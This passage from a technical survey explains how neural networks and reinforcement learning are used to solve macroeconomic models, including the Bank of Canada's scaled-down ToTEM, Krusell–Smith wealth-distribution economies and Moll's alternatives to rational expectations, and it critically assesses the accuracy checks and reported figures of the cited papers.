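The Terms-of-Trade Economic Model (ToTEM) was the Bank's main model for making projections and comparing policies. The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, and they matter in Canada because it exports commodities. Coletti (2023) writes in *A Blueprint for the Fourth Generation* that ToTEM's several production sectors gave the Bank a much deeper understanding of how changes in the terms of trade affect the economy. The full model was far too large for any global method, so Lepetyuk and the Maliars made a smaller version.

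| | ToTEM | Scaled-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 356 | 49 |
| State variables | 215 | 21 |
| Production sectors | 5 | 2 |
| Types of household | 3 | 1 |
| Equations for sticky prices and wages | 8 | 3 |
| Shocks | 52 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | a separate model | three series that evolve on their own |

Four of ToTEM's five sectors use the same technology with different parameters, so the small model merges them and keeps only the commodity sector separate. To test the small model, Lepetyuk and colleagues applied the same shocks to both versions and compared the responses of interest rates, inflation, the exchange rate and output. They also included LENS, the Bank's other projection model, for comparison. The small model's responses were generally closer to ToTEM's than LENS's were. The main exception was inflation after a rise in consumer demand. In ToTEM, extra consumption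 draws labour and capital out of other sectors, which is costly and raises prices. The small model has no such sectors, so inflation responds less at first. The comparison used linear solutions of both versions, so it tests only whether their linear parts match.

### From simulated states to decision rules

With 21 state variables a full grid is impossible, so the algorithm uses a small set of representative states:

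1. Solve the model by perturbation, and simulate the economy with the resulting rules.
2. Group the simulated states into clusters, and keep the average of each cluster.
3. At each of these states, use the network to compute 11 of the model's 49 variables. These are the ones whose future values affect decisions today, such as the exchange rate. Find the other 38 with an equation solver. (In the first round, the perturbation solution supplies the guess for the network.)
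4. Repeat the calculation for the next quarter under 12 combinations of shocks, and average the results to obtain expectations.
5. Insert these expectations into the model's equations, and compute what the 11 variables should be today.
6. Fit the network to these new values, and move its weights a tenth of the way from the old ones to the newly fitted ones.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when the average change in the 11 variables is below one part in ten million.

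Clustering removes near-duplicate states. A simulated economy spends most of its time in similar states, so a thousand ordinary quarters add little information beyond the first few dozen. The procedure starts with each state as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. This mainly saves time, because the equation solver has to run at every state that remains. It also helps with crisis analysis, because each cluster counts once in the fit, however many quarters it contains. Rare states therefore have more influence than they would in a random sample.

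The algorithm builds the clusters only once, from a low-accuracy solution such as the linear one. Ferrari Minesso and Frenzel criticise this shortcut. Lepetyuk and colleagues tested it by updating the clusters as the solution improved, and found practically no effect on accuracy.

The usual training loop reduces the residuals directly. Step 6 instead trains the network to match target values, which are only as good as the decision rules from the previous round. The solver handles the lower bound as one of the equations in step 3, so the bound holds exactly and the network doesn't have to reproduce the kink in the interest rate rule.

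The network is small for deep learning. It has one hidden layer of 11 neurons, and its inputs are the 21 state variables together with all their squares and pairwise products. It has 2,915 weights, only 132 more than the 2,783 coefficients of a less flexible quadratic polynomial for the same 11 output variables.

### Residuals and running time

Lepetyuk and colleagues computed the residuals along a 40-quarter simulation of the crisis, on the grounds that a central bank needs accuracy in the experiments it actually runs. They published them as logarithms, which convert to these percentages:

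| Solution | Largest residual | Average residual |
|---|---|---|
| First-order perturbation | 3.6% | 0.026% |
| Second-order perturbation | 3.3% | 0.014% |
| Neural network | 0.4% | 0.002% |

The averages understate the residuals somewhat because they are averages of logarithms, which give large residuals less weight. An ordinary average over the equations would be about 0.005 percent for the network, still well below the 0.07 percent or so for the linear solution.

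The ranking reverses in the equation for inflation, where the linear solution's average residual is 0.0007 percent and the network's is 0.0027 percent. Both are negligible, but a central bank that cares mostly about inflation could not tell from the overall figures that the linear solution has the smaller residual there. The linear solution's largest residual is in the equation for wage dispersion, which linear solutions ignore.

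The paper's table is the right source for its accuracy figures. The last sentence of the accuracy appendix gives 0.8 percent as the largest residual for the global solution, but that figure is for the polynomials in the 2017 version.

Solving the model with the neural network took about six hours on a four-core desktop computer. The 2017 paper also reports about six hours on the same type of processor, although Lepetyuk and colleagues write that switching to a network increased the running time by up to ten times. At least one of these figures must describe a different set-up. Six hours is acceptable for a research paper but would be a burden for staff who need to re-solve a model many times to estimate its parameters.

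### How Canada reached the lower bound

Canada had no subprime crisis of its own, but about three quarters of its exports go to the United States, and total exports fell by 16 percent in three quarters. To reproduce this, Lepetyuk and colleagues simulated a foreign slump in the full ToTEM and fed the resulting paths of foreign demand, interest rates and commodity prices into the small model. The changes are roughly as large as those in the data, with commodity prices falling by half. In the small model, Canadian exports collapse and the central bank cuts its rate, which reaches the lower bound after about six quarters and stays there for two years.

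All three solutions give nearly the same path, so this finding doesn't depend on the solver. Lepetyuk and colleagues acknowledge that they could have discovered it with linear methods alone.

The finding depends on how much room the model gives the central bank to cut interest rates. The steady-state rate is about 5 percent a year and the floor is two percentage points lower, at about 3 percent, whereas the Bank's actual floor was 0.25 percent. The simulation also starts with the rate one point below its steady state, because the long-run rate taken from ToTEM was considerably higher than the Canadian rate of the time. So the experiment shows that a foreign slump of realistic size can use up two points of room.

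The result is weaker evidence that foreign demand was the only cause. A fall in Canadian consumer demand could produce an equally long episode, but the shock had to reach 12 percent, and investment rose during the slump, unlike in real recessions. However, an equal mix of the foreign and domestic shocks looked realistic.

With an inflation target of 3 percent instead of 2, the interest rate never reaches the bound in the same slump, and all three solutions again agree. The higher target raises the steady-state interest rate by one point, so the central bank can cut by three points instead of two, and this slump requires a cut between those sizes. A somewhat deeper slump would still reach the bound. The simulation also assumes that everyone believes the new target. Lepetyuk and colleagues doubt that a central bank could easily convince people of it, given how persistently low inflation had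 been in many rich countries.

More surprisingly, the bound hardly mattered. In long simulations with the network, removing it changed average inflation by only 0.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with 18 in an earlier estimate for the United States. Lepetyuk and colleagues attribute the difference to firms and unions that set prices and wages by a rule of thumb, based on past inflation and the target. These make up 48 percent of domestic price-setters and 69 percent of wage-setters in the model. A forward-looking firm cuts its price today if it expects a slump that the central bank will be unable to fight, but a rule-of-thumb firm doesn't. In a second-order solution without the rule-of-thumb firms and unions, deflation was noticeably deeper.

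The bound's small effect therefore follows from the model's assumptions. Measuring it still required a global solver, because the linear methods that can impose a lower bound ignore how uncertainty about the future affects behaviour today.

### Where the solutions disagreed

The solvers produced visibly different results when Lepetyuk and colleagues simulated the move to a 3 percent target without a crisis. Consumption and investment rose smoothly in the linear solution, but fluctuated and at times fell in the nonlinear ones.

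Most of this difference came from where the simulations started. A linear solution ignores how large future shocks might be, so without shocks the economy settles at the ordinary steady state. In a nonlinear solution people respond to risk, and the economy settles somewhere else. Every simulation had started at the ordinary steady state, so the nonlinear economies were adjusting to the new target while also drifting to their own resting points. Once each simulation began at its own resting point, the paths looked like shifted copies of one another. A bank comparing two solvers could easily mistake such a difference for solver error.

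After this correction, the solutions still disagreed about output, which rises in the network solution and falls in the second-order one. The difference in sign means little, because the changes are only around 0.1 percent and the network's largest residual in the crisis simulation was 0.4 percent. Lepetyuk and colleagues had noted in 2017 that perturbation is more accurate near the steady state, where their global polynomials lost some accuracy by also fitting distant states.

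A much larger difference came from an assumption that economists usually consider harmless. Models of small open economies need something to stop the country from lending or borrowing without limit. The small ToTEM uses a risk premium $\kappa$ that rises when foreign assets $b$ fall below their normal level $\bar b$. Two common versions are

$$\kappa = \varsigma\,(\bar b - b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa = \varsigma\left(e^{\bar b - b} - 1\right)$$

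Near $\bar b$ the two versions of the premium are practically the same, and a linear solver treats them as identical. With $\varsigma$ at the model's value of 0.0083, a fall in foreign assets equal to one quarter's output raises the premium by 0.83 percentage points in the first version and 1.43 in the second. Replacing the first version with the second in the crisis simulation visibly changed the path of inflation. The authors call this their most striking result, but they obtained it with second-order perturbation rather than the network.

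This result also weakens the case for using the small model as a stand-in for ToTEM. The two versions respond alike when solved linearly, but models with identical linear solutions can behave differently in a crisis, so the nonlinear findings may not hold for the full model.

Lepetyuk and colleagues also disclose that in 2017 the polynomial solver converged only after they had scaled down the volatility of the shocks, which made the nonlinear effects smaller. The two papers' tables of shock volatilities are identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the change. With the network and realistic volatility, nonlinear effects became more important, although the three solutions for the crisis still looked alike. The reassuring advice to the Bank held up for that scenario, but the 2017 calculation was weaker evidence for it than it appeared.

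### The Bank's later practice

The Bank does not appear to have adopted the network for its projections. In 2017, before the 2020 paper came out, it had already replaced the version of ToTEM on which the small model was based. Corrigan, Desgagnés and colleagues (2021), including Lepetyuk, describe the successor in *ToTEM III*. Its additions include household debt and a better model of the housing market. In a Bank of Canada review, *Occasionally binding constraints in large models*, Swarbrick (2021) ruled out global methods for medium-sized and large models because of the curse of dimensionality and compared faster approximations instead.

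In October 2023 Coletti described ToTEM and LENS as the current projection models, and the staff still simulated a log-linear version of ToTEM. The Bank planned to replace both models with a new one, known internally as NexGen, once it was complete and fully tested. The plan mentions machine learning as a possible aid to estimation and short-term forecasting.

NexGen's core is to be smaller than either existing model, which would make a global solution easier. One option for its inflation equation is a curve that is flat when inflation pressure is low and steep when it is high, which could help explain the surge in prices after the pandemic. A linear solution would replace that curve with a straight line, so if the Bank chooses the curve, the choice of solver will probably matter more than it did in the small ToTEM.

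## The Krusell–Smith economy: solving a model with a wealth distribution

The growth model and the small ToTEM each contain one kind of household, so neither can show how a recession affects people with savings differently from people without. In 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published a method for solving a model in which households differ in wealth. Their model has become a common test for neural network solvers because its state is in principle enormous, yet an older method already solves it well enough to check a network's solution against.

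### Why each household needs to know everyone's wealth

*DeepHAM* (Han, Yang and E, 2021) uses a standard quarterly version of the economy. Households with a job earn the wage, less a tax that pays for unemployment benefits equal to 15 percent of the wage. Nobody can borrow or buy insurance against losing a job, so households save to protect themselves, and firms rent their savings as capital. Productivity is either 1 percent above or below normal, and each spell lasts eight quarters on average. The model's probabilities imply unemployment of 4 percent in good times and 10 percent in bad times.

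The return on savings $r$ and the wage $w$ depend on productivity $Z$, average capital $K$ and labour $L$:

$$r = \alpha Z\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha-1} \qquad w = (1-\alpha)Z\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

To decide how much to save, a household has to forecast both, and so it has to forecast $K$. Next quarter's capital is the sum of what everybody saves today, which depends on how wealthy each of them is. Suppose one unit of wealth moves from a rich household, which would have saved 0.95 of it, to a jobless household with no savings, which eats all of it. Average wealth today is unchanged, but total savings fall by 0.95. A household that knew only the average would miss this. In principle it needs the whole distribution of wealth, and a forecast of how that distribution will change in every later quarter. (Whether real households do anything of the kind is a separate dispute.)

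### Krusell and Smith's shortcut

Krusell and Smith let households forecast with average capital alone, using a rule of the form

$$\ln K' = a + b \ln K$$

with one pair of coefficients for good times and another for bad. A household then has only four state variables, namely its own wealth, its job status, average capital and productivity. The method goes in a circle:

1. Guess the four coefficients.
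2. Solve the household's saving problem on a grid, taking the forecasting rule as given.
3. Simulate a large number of households over many periods.
4. Regress next period's average capital on this period's, and go back to step 2 with the new coefficients until they stop changing.

The regression's R², the share of the variation in capital that the rule explains, was above 0.99999. Economists call this result approximate aggregation.

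If every household saved a fixed amount plus the same share of its wealth, total savings would depend only on average wealth, however unequal the distribution. Households in this economy come close to following that rule, except for those with almost no wealth, who own too little capital to change the total much. Average wealth therefore almost entirely determines total savings.

### How a high R² can hide a poor forecast

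Wouter den Haan showed in 2010 that the R² is a weak test of the forecasting rule. It measures forecasts only one period ahead, each starting from the true capital stock, and it compares their errors with the total variation in capital. Capital moves slowly, so almost any rule does well. If the correlation between capital in one quarter and the next is 0.99, a rule that always forecasts "no change" has an R² of 0.98.

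Small errors can also accumulate, as they did for the grain household. Suppose capital typically deviates from its average by 2.5 percent. An R² of 0.9999 then means a typical forecast error of 0.025 percent. If 96 percent of any gap carries over to the next quarter, and the rule makes an error of this size in the same direction every quarter for ten years, its forecast ends up 0.5 percent off. With an R² of 0.99, it ends up 5 percent off, which is twice the typical deviation in capital. The regression makes the errors average zero over the whole sample, but they can still all go in the same direction during a long slump.

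Den Haan's remedy is to run the rule over a long period without correction, as described earlier, using each forecast of capital as the starting point for the next. The largest gap between these forecasts and the simulated economy's path shows how wrong a household would be if it relied on the rule for long-range plans. The test takes almost no extra computation, since step 3 has already produced the simulated path.

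### Feeding in every household

Maliar and colleagues dropped the forecasting rule and gave the network the wealth and productivity of every simulated household. With 1,000 households and one productivity level for the economy, there were 2,001 state variables. The network also received the wealth and productivity of the household whose decision it was computing, so those two values appeared twice. An ordinary regression would break down with duplicate inputs, but the network still worked. It had two layers of 64 neurons and about 132,000 weights.

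The Euler equation averages over next period's shocks, and every household has its own. Even with only two possible values for each, there would be $2^{1000}$ combinations, a number with 302 digits. The program therefore has to use random draws, and these cause trouble when the loss squares them. Let $f(\varepsilon)$ be the residual computed with one draw $\varepsilon$. Training should reduce the square of its average, but squaring a single draw gives, on average,

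$$E\left[f(\varepsilon)^2\right] = \left(E f\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var} f$$

Suppose the true residual is 0.1 percent and the draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 percent. The squared residual, which training should minimize, is 0.000001, while the variance is 0.0004, or 400 times larger. Training would then mostly reduce the variance. It could do this by making households save too much, because wealthier households' consumption reacts less to bad luck. Averaging 400 draws at each state would only reduce the variance to the size of the squared residual.

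Multiplying two independent draws, the remedy mentioned earlier, removes the variance:

$$E\left[f(\varepsilon_1)\,f(\varepsilon_2)\right] = \left(E f\right)^2$$

Maliar and colleagues call this the all-in-one operator, because a single random sample covers both the states and the future shocks. It needs two sets of shocks per state, however many households there are.

The disadvantage is a very noisy loss. A single product can be negative even when the code is correct. In the example, the standard deviation of a single product is about 0.0004, so averaging about 160,000 products only reduces the noise to 0.000001, the size of the quantity being estimated. The loss can still guide training because the noise averages out over many steps, but it is a poor measure of accuracy, which has to be tested in a separate calculation with a careful average over shocks.

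The borrowing limit requires one more device. A household that has run out of money would like to spend more than it can, so its Euler equation doesn't hold. Let $s$ be the share of its available money that it saves, and let $h$ be the expected value of saving one more unit, relative to the value of spending it now. Then $s$ and $1-h$ cannot be negative, and at least one of them must be zero. A single equation, known as the Fischer–Burmeister function, expresses all of this:

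$$\Psi(s,\,1-h) = s + (1-h) - \sqrt{s^2 + (1-h)^2} = 0$$

The expectation in $h$ is now under a square root, where the two-draw trick doesn't work. Maliar and colleagues therefore approximate $h$ separately and add a term that makes it match the expectation. With $g(\varepsilon)$ for the relative value of saving under one draw and $v$ for a chosen weight, the loss is the average of

$$\Psi(s,\,1-h)^2 + v\,\left[g(\varepsilon_1)-h\right]\left[g(\varepsilon_2)-h\right]$$

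After training, the residuals were generally below 0.1 percent. Two other versions of the solver, one maximising lifetime utility directly and one based on the value function, gave decision rules that looked nearly the same. This agreement is useful evidence against a mistake in one of the loss functions, but weaker evidence against problems that all three versions share, such as the choice of training states.

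The comparison with Krusell and Smith's shortcut is harder to interpret. A solution that used only mean wealth gave a slightly but systematically higher decision rule than the full network, and adding a second summary statistic, related to the spread of wealth, moved the rule further from the full network's. Small networks came closer to the full one as they gained neurons. Maliar and colleagues conclude that a network finds better summaries of the distribution than statistics chosen by guesswork. But their reference solution is itself a network, so we would expect other networks to approach it. Extra information about the distribution also should not make an accurate solution worse. If it did here, part of the difference probably comes from training, and the comparison can't show which solution is more accurate.

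Maliar and colleagues report that, with 1,000 households, the regression of capital on past capital and productivity has an R² of 0.9977. The typical forecast error is then about 5 percent of capital's normal variation, compared with 0.3 percent at an R² of 0.99999. They point out that productivity in their version varies continuously, whereas Krusell and Smith could fit separate rules for good and bad times. Yet the R² is even lower, 0.9837, in the version with a single household, where inequality cannot be the reason because average wealth is the entire distribution. Next period's capital should then be an exact function of capital and productivity, and in growth models of this kind that function is close to a straight line in logarithms. Solver error is therefore a plausible explanation for the low R², although the table alone can't establish it.

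### Letting training choose the summary

DeepHAM, the method of Han and colleagues, keeps the idea of a summary but doesn't fix it in advance. A small network turns each household's wealth $a_i$ into a number $q(a_i)$, and the program averages these over all $N$ households:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(a_i)$$

If $q(a) = a$, $Q$ is mean wealth. Training can change $q$ to any other function that leads to better decisions. Han and colleagues call $Q$ a generalised moment. A second network takes $Q$, productivity, and a household's own wealth and job status, and returns that household's consumption.

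The training objective is one household's discounted utility and contains no Euler equation. The program simulates 50 households for 150 quarters and adjusts the decision rule to raise that utility. It uses a separate network to estimate the household's value after the 150 quarters, and trains this network on the utility that households obtain along simulated paths of 800 quarters. Errors in this estimate still matter, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the value after 150 quarters has a weight of about 22 percent.

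The program adjusts one household's rule while holding everyone else's fixed, then gives the new rule to all. If it instead adjusted all the rules together to raise average utility, it would find the choice of a planner who takes into account how saving changes wages and returns, which a single household ignores. Han and colleagues compute both outcomes for an economy with very unequal wealth and no aggregate shocks, and the planner's capital stock is 3.9 times the market's. A programmer who forgot to hold the other rules fixed could see the objective converge smoothly even though the solution was badly wrong. Checking whether any single household would gain by changing its own decision would expose the mistake.

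Han and colleagues measure accuracy by the Bellman error, the gap between a household's computed lifetime utility at a state and the highest it could reach by choosing this quarter's consumption afresh. The average error is 0.0253 for Krusell and Smith's method, 0.0184 for DeepHAM with mean wealth, and 0.0153 for DeepHAM with one generalised moment. DeepHAM therefore reduces the error by 27 and 40 percent relative to Krusell and Smith's method, although the paper's introduction gives 37.5 and 54.2 percent, which don't match its own table. Adding a second generalised moment barely lowers the error further.

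These numbers are easier to judge when converted to consumption. With log utility and a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent 1 percent rise in consumption adds about 1 to lifetime utility, so the errors are equivalent to 0.025 percent of consumption for the old method and 0.015 percent for the new one. Both are tiny, but they cover a single quarter, and if the errors in every quarter had the same sign, they could add up to a hundred times as much. Lifetime utility is also an insensitive measure of error, as the grain household showed.

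The learned function $q$ is concave, so an extra unit of wealth raises $Q$ more if a poor household receives it. If a government unexpectedly moved wealth from the richest households to the poorest, mean wealth would stay the same but $Q$ would rise, and households in the middle would become slightly worse off. Han and colleagues explain that fewer people would be at the borrowing limit, so the economy would save more, which would raise wages and lower the return on savings. In their calibration, a middle household loses more from the lower return than it gains from the higher wage.

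Krusell and Smith's method with mean wealth gives an immediate effect of exactly zero on these households, because in that method their welfare depends on other households' wealth only through the mean. It therefore can't serve as a benchmark for this result. The two methods produce nearly identical simulated paths of capital and consumption, but that agreement doesn't test the effect on these households.

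Han and colleagues also tried giving their network the full list of 50 households. Its lowest error was 0.0225, with 51,201 weights and almost three hours of training. Using one generalised moment instead gave an error of 0.0151 with 938 weights and one hour of training. With 80 households, the full-list network was unreliable unless it trained for longer, and more than 80 would not fit in memory, even on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. Maliar and colleagues had handled 1,000 households on an ordinary computer. However, Han and colleagues' experiment used DeepHAM's objective, which has to keep long simulations in memory, so it does not test Maliar and colleagues' method.

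### Shock histories and built-in shapes

Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička replace the distribution with the history of recent shocks. The grain household shows why this can work. Its capital follows $\ln K' = \ln(\alpha\beta) + \ln z + \alpha \ln K$. Substituting this equation repeatedly for earlier capital, back $T$ periods, leaves a sum of past shocks plus $\alpha^T$ times the logarithm of capital $T$ periods ago. If $\alpha$ is one third, the weight $\alpha^T$ is less than 0.002 percent after ten periods.

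More persistent economies need much longer histories. If 96 percent of a deviation carries over each quarter, 100 quarters of shocks leave 1.7 percent of the original deviation unexplained. If 99 percent carries over, they leave 37 percent unexplained, and it takes about 460 quarters to get below 1 percent. The user can predict this error and reduce it by lengthening the history, whereas nobody knows in advance how much information a set of summary statistics leaves out.

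In models with unequal households, the network doesn't return one household's consumption. It returns a complete consumption function, as a list of values at increasing levels of wealth, which the program then applies to every household. Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička build the known properties of that function into the network. Economic theory says that in many such models consumption rises with wealth, but by less and less. At the lowest wealth level, the network gives a share $m_0$ of available money to consume, between 0 and 1. For each higher level $j$ it gives a negative number $d_j$, and the program computes the share that the household spends out of the next bit of money as

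$$m_j = m_0\, e^{\,d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_j}$$

If $m_0$ is 1, $d_1$ is −0.5 and $d_2$ is −0.7, the household spends 61 percent of the first extra unit and 30 percent of the second. Whatever the weights are, these shares lie between 0 and 1 and fall as wealth rises, so consumption has the right shape and no household exceeds the borrowing limit.

These guarantees cover the shape of the function but not its level, so a network that makes every household consume 2 percent too much still satisfies all of them. The restriction must also be true of the model. When people can choose to retire early, consumption may not follow such a smooth curve, and a network that imposed one would hide the feature the economist wants to study.

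The most direct accuracy check in the paper uses a growth model with one household. The average Euler error is below 0.005 percent, and 99.9 percent of errors are below 0.025 percent. The decision rule differs from a fine-grid solution by less than 0.005 percent on average. The two measures agree well here, but Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička warn that this cannot be generalised to other models.

### Which designs are easier to inspect

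| | Every household | DeepHAM | Shock history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind the figures | Krusell–Smith, 1,000 households | Krusell–Smith, 50 households | growth model, one household |
| What the network receives about the economy | everyone's wealth and productivity, aggregate productivity | one learned average, aggregate productivity | 100 past productivity shocks |
| Reported error | Euler residuals generally below 0.1% | average Bellman error equivalent to 0.015% of consumption | average Euler error below 0.005% |
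| Running time | 12 hours, ordinary computer | 1.5 hours, A100 graphics processor | 4 minutes, T4 graphics processor |
| Checked against | two other losses, mean-wealth solution | Krusell and Smith's method | fine-grid solution |

The errors in the table measure different things in different models, so they don't rank the methods. (Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička use the Krusell–Smith economy to explain their idea, but their applications are other models.)

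A network that receives every household as a separate input is the hardest to interpret, but a reviewer can easily test it by changing the order of the households and running it again. The true decision rule doesn't depend on their order, so any change in the answer is solver error. DeepHAM passes this test automatically because it averages over households, so passing is not evidence that it is accurate.

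DeepHAM offers a single curve, which is more useful to an economist, who can plot $q$ against wealth and check whether its shape makes sense. A zigzag would be a reason to distrust the solution, and a straight line would mean that only mean wealth matters. Checking the shapes is harder with several generalised moments, because training could mix the same information into them in many different ways.

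Shock histories are suited to studying how the economy responds to a shock, because the modeller can change one past shock and compare the results directly. But a bank that wants to start a scenario from today's measured wealth distribution can't enter that distribution, and has to find a history of shocks that leads to a similar one. A surprise transfer from rich to poor would leave the inputs unchanged unless the modeller had included such transfers among the shocks.

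The design that changes the standard method least may be the easiest to audit. *Accelerating the Krusell-Smith Algorithm with Deep Learning* (Yokomoto, 2026) keeps the forecasting rules and uses networks only for the value and decision functions. It studies models with many different firms, where no formula gives the market-clearing price. The standard method must search for that price in every simulated period and solve the firms' problem again for each guess. Yokomoto makes the price an input to the network, so trying another price takes only one quick evaluation. A model that used to take six days to solve now takes 102 minutes, and its results match the published benchmark.

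A reviewer of Yokomoto's solution can still read the coefficients of the forecasting rules and apply den Haan's test to them. But the method retains any error caused by describing the distribution with so few numbers.

### When mean wealth no longer helps

All this agreement with Krusell and Smith's method comes from an economy in which mean wealth captures almost everything that matters about the wealth distribution, so a network that ignored the rest of the distribution would pass most of the same tests. Inequality is also mild in some versions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one household has nearly everything, is 0.43 in the 1,000-household economy of Maliar and colleagues. It is 0.86 in the economy that Han and colleagues use for the planner's problem, with parameters chosen to match US wealth inequality.

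The shortcut fails completely if households can save only by lending to one another. Every bond that one household owns is another household's debt, so average bond wealth is always zero and can't help forecast the interest rate. That rate depends on how much households want to lend and borrow, and therefore on who has the wealth. It also has no formula like the one for $r$ above, so the solver has to find the rate at which lending equals borrowing.

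Azinovic-Yang and Žemlička solve a model with some of these difficulties. It has 72 generations of households, who save in capital and bonds. In any normal year, the economy has a 6 percent chance of entering a disaster, in which capital wears out faster. Older people own most of the capital, so a disaster changes both total wealth and its distribution between generations. The supply of bonds is fixed, so average bond holdings never change, and average capital doesn't measure how much each generation owns.

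The network's design ensures that the bond market clears. Training starts with no bonds, finds the price at which somebody would buy the first one, and then increases the supply in small steps. The average error in the households' equations is about 0.03 percent, and 99.9 percent of errors are below 0.32 percent for every age group and both assets.

These errors are small, but here there is no grid solution to check the prices against, and small errors alone don't show that the prices are close to the true ones. If the model had more than one equilibrium, training that increased the bond supply in small steps would tend to follow the equilibrium where it began, and small errors wouldn't reveal the others.

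DeepHAM doesn't currently cover such models because it requires an explicit formula for prices. Han and colleagues note that this requirement also excludes models in which today's inflation depends on the inflation people expect, such as the New Keynesian models that central banks use.

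## The proposal to let households forecast prices more simply

The solvers for the Krusell–Smith economy all handle the wealth distribution in some way, because the model assumes that households use it to forecast prices. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2024) argues that economists should drop this assumption instead of building ever stronger solvers.

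The assumption, which John Muth proposed in 1961, is called rational expectations. It means that people's forecasts match the model's forecasts. In Muth's example, firms decide how much to produce before they know the price. The price depends on how much they all produce, and therefore on the price they expected. Under rational expectations, they expect the price that results, on average, when everyone expects it, so the economist needs no data on what firms believe.

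This becomes far more demanding when households are unequal. Moll gives the example of someone who is considering a mortgage and wants to predict interest rates. In the model, this person knows that interest rates depend on who owns which assets across the whole economy, and so forecasts everybody's assets first. Moll considers it self-evident that real people don't do this.

The borrower cares only about the interest rate, but the best forecast of that rate requires more than today's rate. Two economies can have the same rate today and different wealth distributions, and their rates will then differ tomorrow. Simulating the distribution takes little computation, because once the decision rules are known, the program can move everyone's wealth forward one period with simple arithmetic. The heavy computation arises only because the distribution is an input to each household's decision.

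Moll also objects to Krusell and Smith's shortcut, because he knows of no evidence that people forecast average wealth to predict interest rates. He thinks a variant in which households forecast prices from current prices is more promising.

### What could replace rational expectations

Moll sets three criteria for a replacement for rational forecasts. First, it has to make the household's problem smaller. This rules out several well-known behavioural theories, such as "cognitive discounting", in which people shrink the rational forecast towards a normal value, because solving the model still requires computing the rational forecast. Second, it should fit the evidence on how people forecast, including surveys in which they disagree widely. Third, beliefs must respond to what happens in the model. They should be roughly right in a stable economy with a long price history, and they should change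 when policy changes.

The last criterion addresses the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in past data can break down under a new policy because people change their expectations. The critique would apply to a bank that fed existing survey answers into a model and then simulated a new policy.

Moll discusses several candidates and calls the case for them speculative:

- **Measured expectations.** The modeller takes beliefs from surveys and finds the prices that clear markets given those beliefs.
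- **Least-squares learning.** Households estimate a forecasting equation from past prices and update it as data arrive. In the simplest case, the forecast is the average of all past prices.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Households try out decisions and move towards those that bring higher rewards.
- **Rules of thumb.** Households use a forecasting model that is deliberately too simple.

### Structural reinforcement learning

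Yang, Wang and colleagues, including Moll, developed the third candidate into a solver in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025). The model's households see their own wealth and income, the economy-wide shock and today's prices. They also know their preferences, their budget and the odds that their income will change, which is the "structural" part, but they don't know how prices evolve.

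One of the test models is the Huggett economy, where households can save only by lending to one another. Here the solver uses no neural network. It stores the decision rule as a table with 200 levels of wealth, 3 of individual income, 20 interest rates and 30 levels of aggregate income, or 360,000 entries in all. It fills in the table as follows:

1. Start from a rule that would be right if incomes and interest rates never changed.
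2. Simulate 512 histories of the economy, each 170 years long, with the current table.
3. In every simulated year, add up what all households would save at each of the 20 interest rates, and interpolate to find the rate at which lending equals borrowing.
4. Calculate the average lifetime utility of households that face these price histories, starting from every combination of wealth and income.
5. Change the table entries in the direction that raises this utility, with the price histories held fixed, because a single household can't move the interest rate.
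6. Simulate again with the new table, and stop when no entry changes by more than 0.0003.

Step 3 saves much of the time because, as in Yokomoto's method, trying another price doesn't require solving the decision problem again.

The result is a restricted perceptions equilibrium, in which markets clear and no other rule based on the same information would give households higher expected utility on the price paths that their own behaviour generates. A household that tracked the wealth distribution might do better, but the definition excludes rules that use that information. Scheidegger observes that machine learning here helps define the equilibrium instead of only computing one that economists had already defined.

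On a single A100 graphics processor, the average running time was 57 seconds for the Krusell–Smith model, 75 seconds for the Huggett model and 200 seconds for a small heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) model, which adds slowly adjusting prices and a central bank. Traditional methods have struggled with the last two. A comparison of solution methods published in 2010 originally had the Huggett model with aggregate shocks as one of its two benchmarks, but the organisers dropped it because no team could solve it. In the HANK model, firms learn how to set prices from the same simulated histories as the households.

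### How much the simplification changes the answer

Yang and colleagues first gave the interest rate a fixed random process of its own, and their table was almost indistinguishable from a standard dynamic programming solution. This is good evidence that the optimisation works, but it can't show what is lost by ignoring the distribution, because in this test today's rate contains everything that helps to forecast tomorrow's.

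In the Krusell–Smith model, the proposal's solution and DeepHAM's produced nearly identical paths for aggregate consumption and capital from the same starting distribution and shocks. But labour is fixed in this version, so households that see productivity and the return on capital can work out average capital exactly from the formula for the return. They therefore know as much as Krusell and Smith's households do, and average capital is known to be nearly sufficient for forecasting prices in this economy.

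The Huggett model is a harder case because its interest rate has no such formula. When Yang and colleagues let households also remember last year's rate, consumption hardly changed, which suggests that one more year of prices adds little. The result is weaker evidence on whether the wealth distribution contains useful information that no short price history reveals. The paper does not include a full rational-expectations solution of this model, which would be needed to settle that question.

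The HANK model also lacks such a benchmark. Ten training runs gave similar decision rules, though the rule for how firms set prices varied somewhat more than the others. Because that rule determines inflation, it is the one a central bank would want to check most tightly. Using fewer simulated histories makes such differences larger. With 24 histories instead of 512, the runs for the Krusell–Smith model gave substantially different results for wealthy households, which rarely appear in the simulations.

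### A household that learns from scratch

The household knows much less in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021), by Chen, Joseph and other economists from the Bank of England and academia. The model has only one household, so inequality plays no part. The household doesn't know its Euler equation or how the economy works. It chooses consumption, bonds and working hours, then observes its utility. One neural network makes the choices and another estimates their long-run value. Over about 2.5 million training steps, the household also tries random deviations from its choices and shifts towards those that give better results.

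Because the interest rate cannot fall below zero, the model has two steady states for inflation: the central bank's target of 4 percent a year and a trap at about 0.6 percent. Each can occur whether or not the government raises taxes enough to stabilise its debt, which makes four cases. Under least-squares learning, households settle in only two of them. The reinforcement learner got close to the steady state in all four, and Chen and colleagues conclude that an economy could end up in more states than economists had thought.

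The experiment supports this only in part. Each run restricted the household's states and choices to a region around the steady state being studied, with the shocks switched off. The runs therefore show that a household already near the trap can learn to stay there, but not that an economy would enter it.

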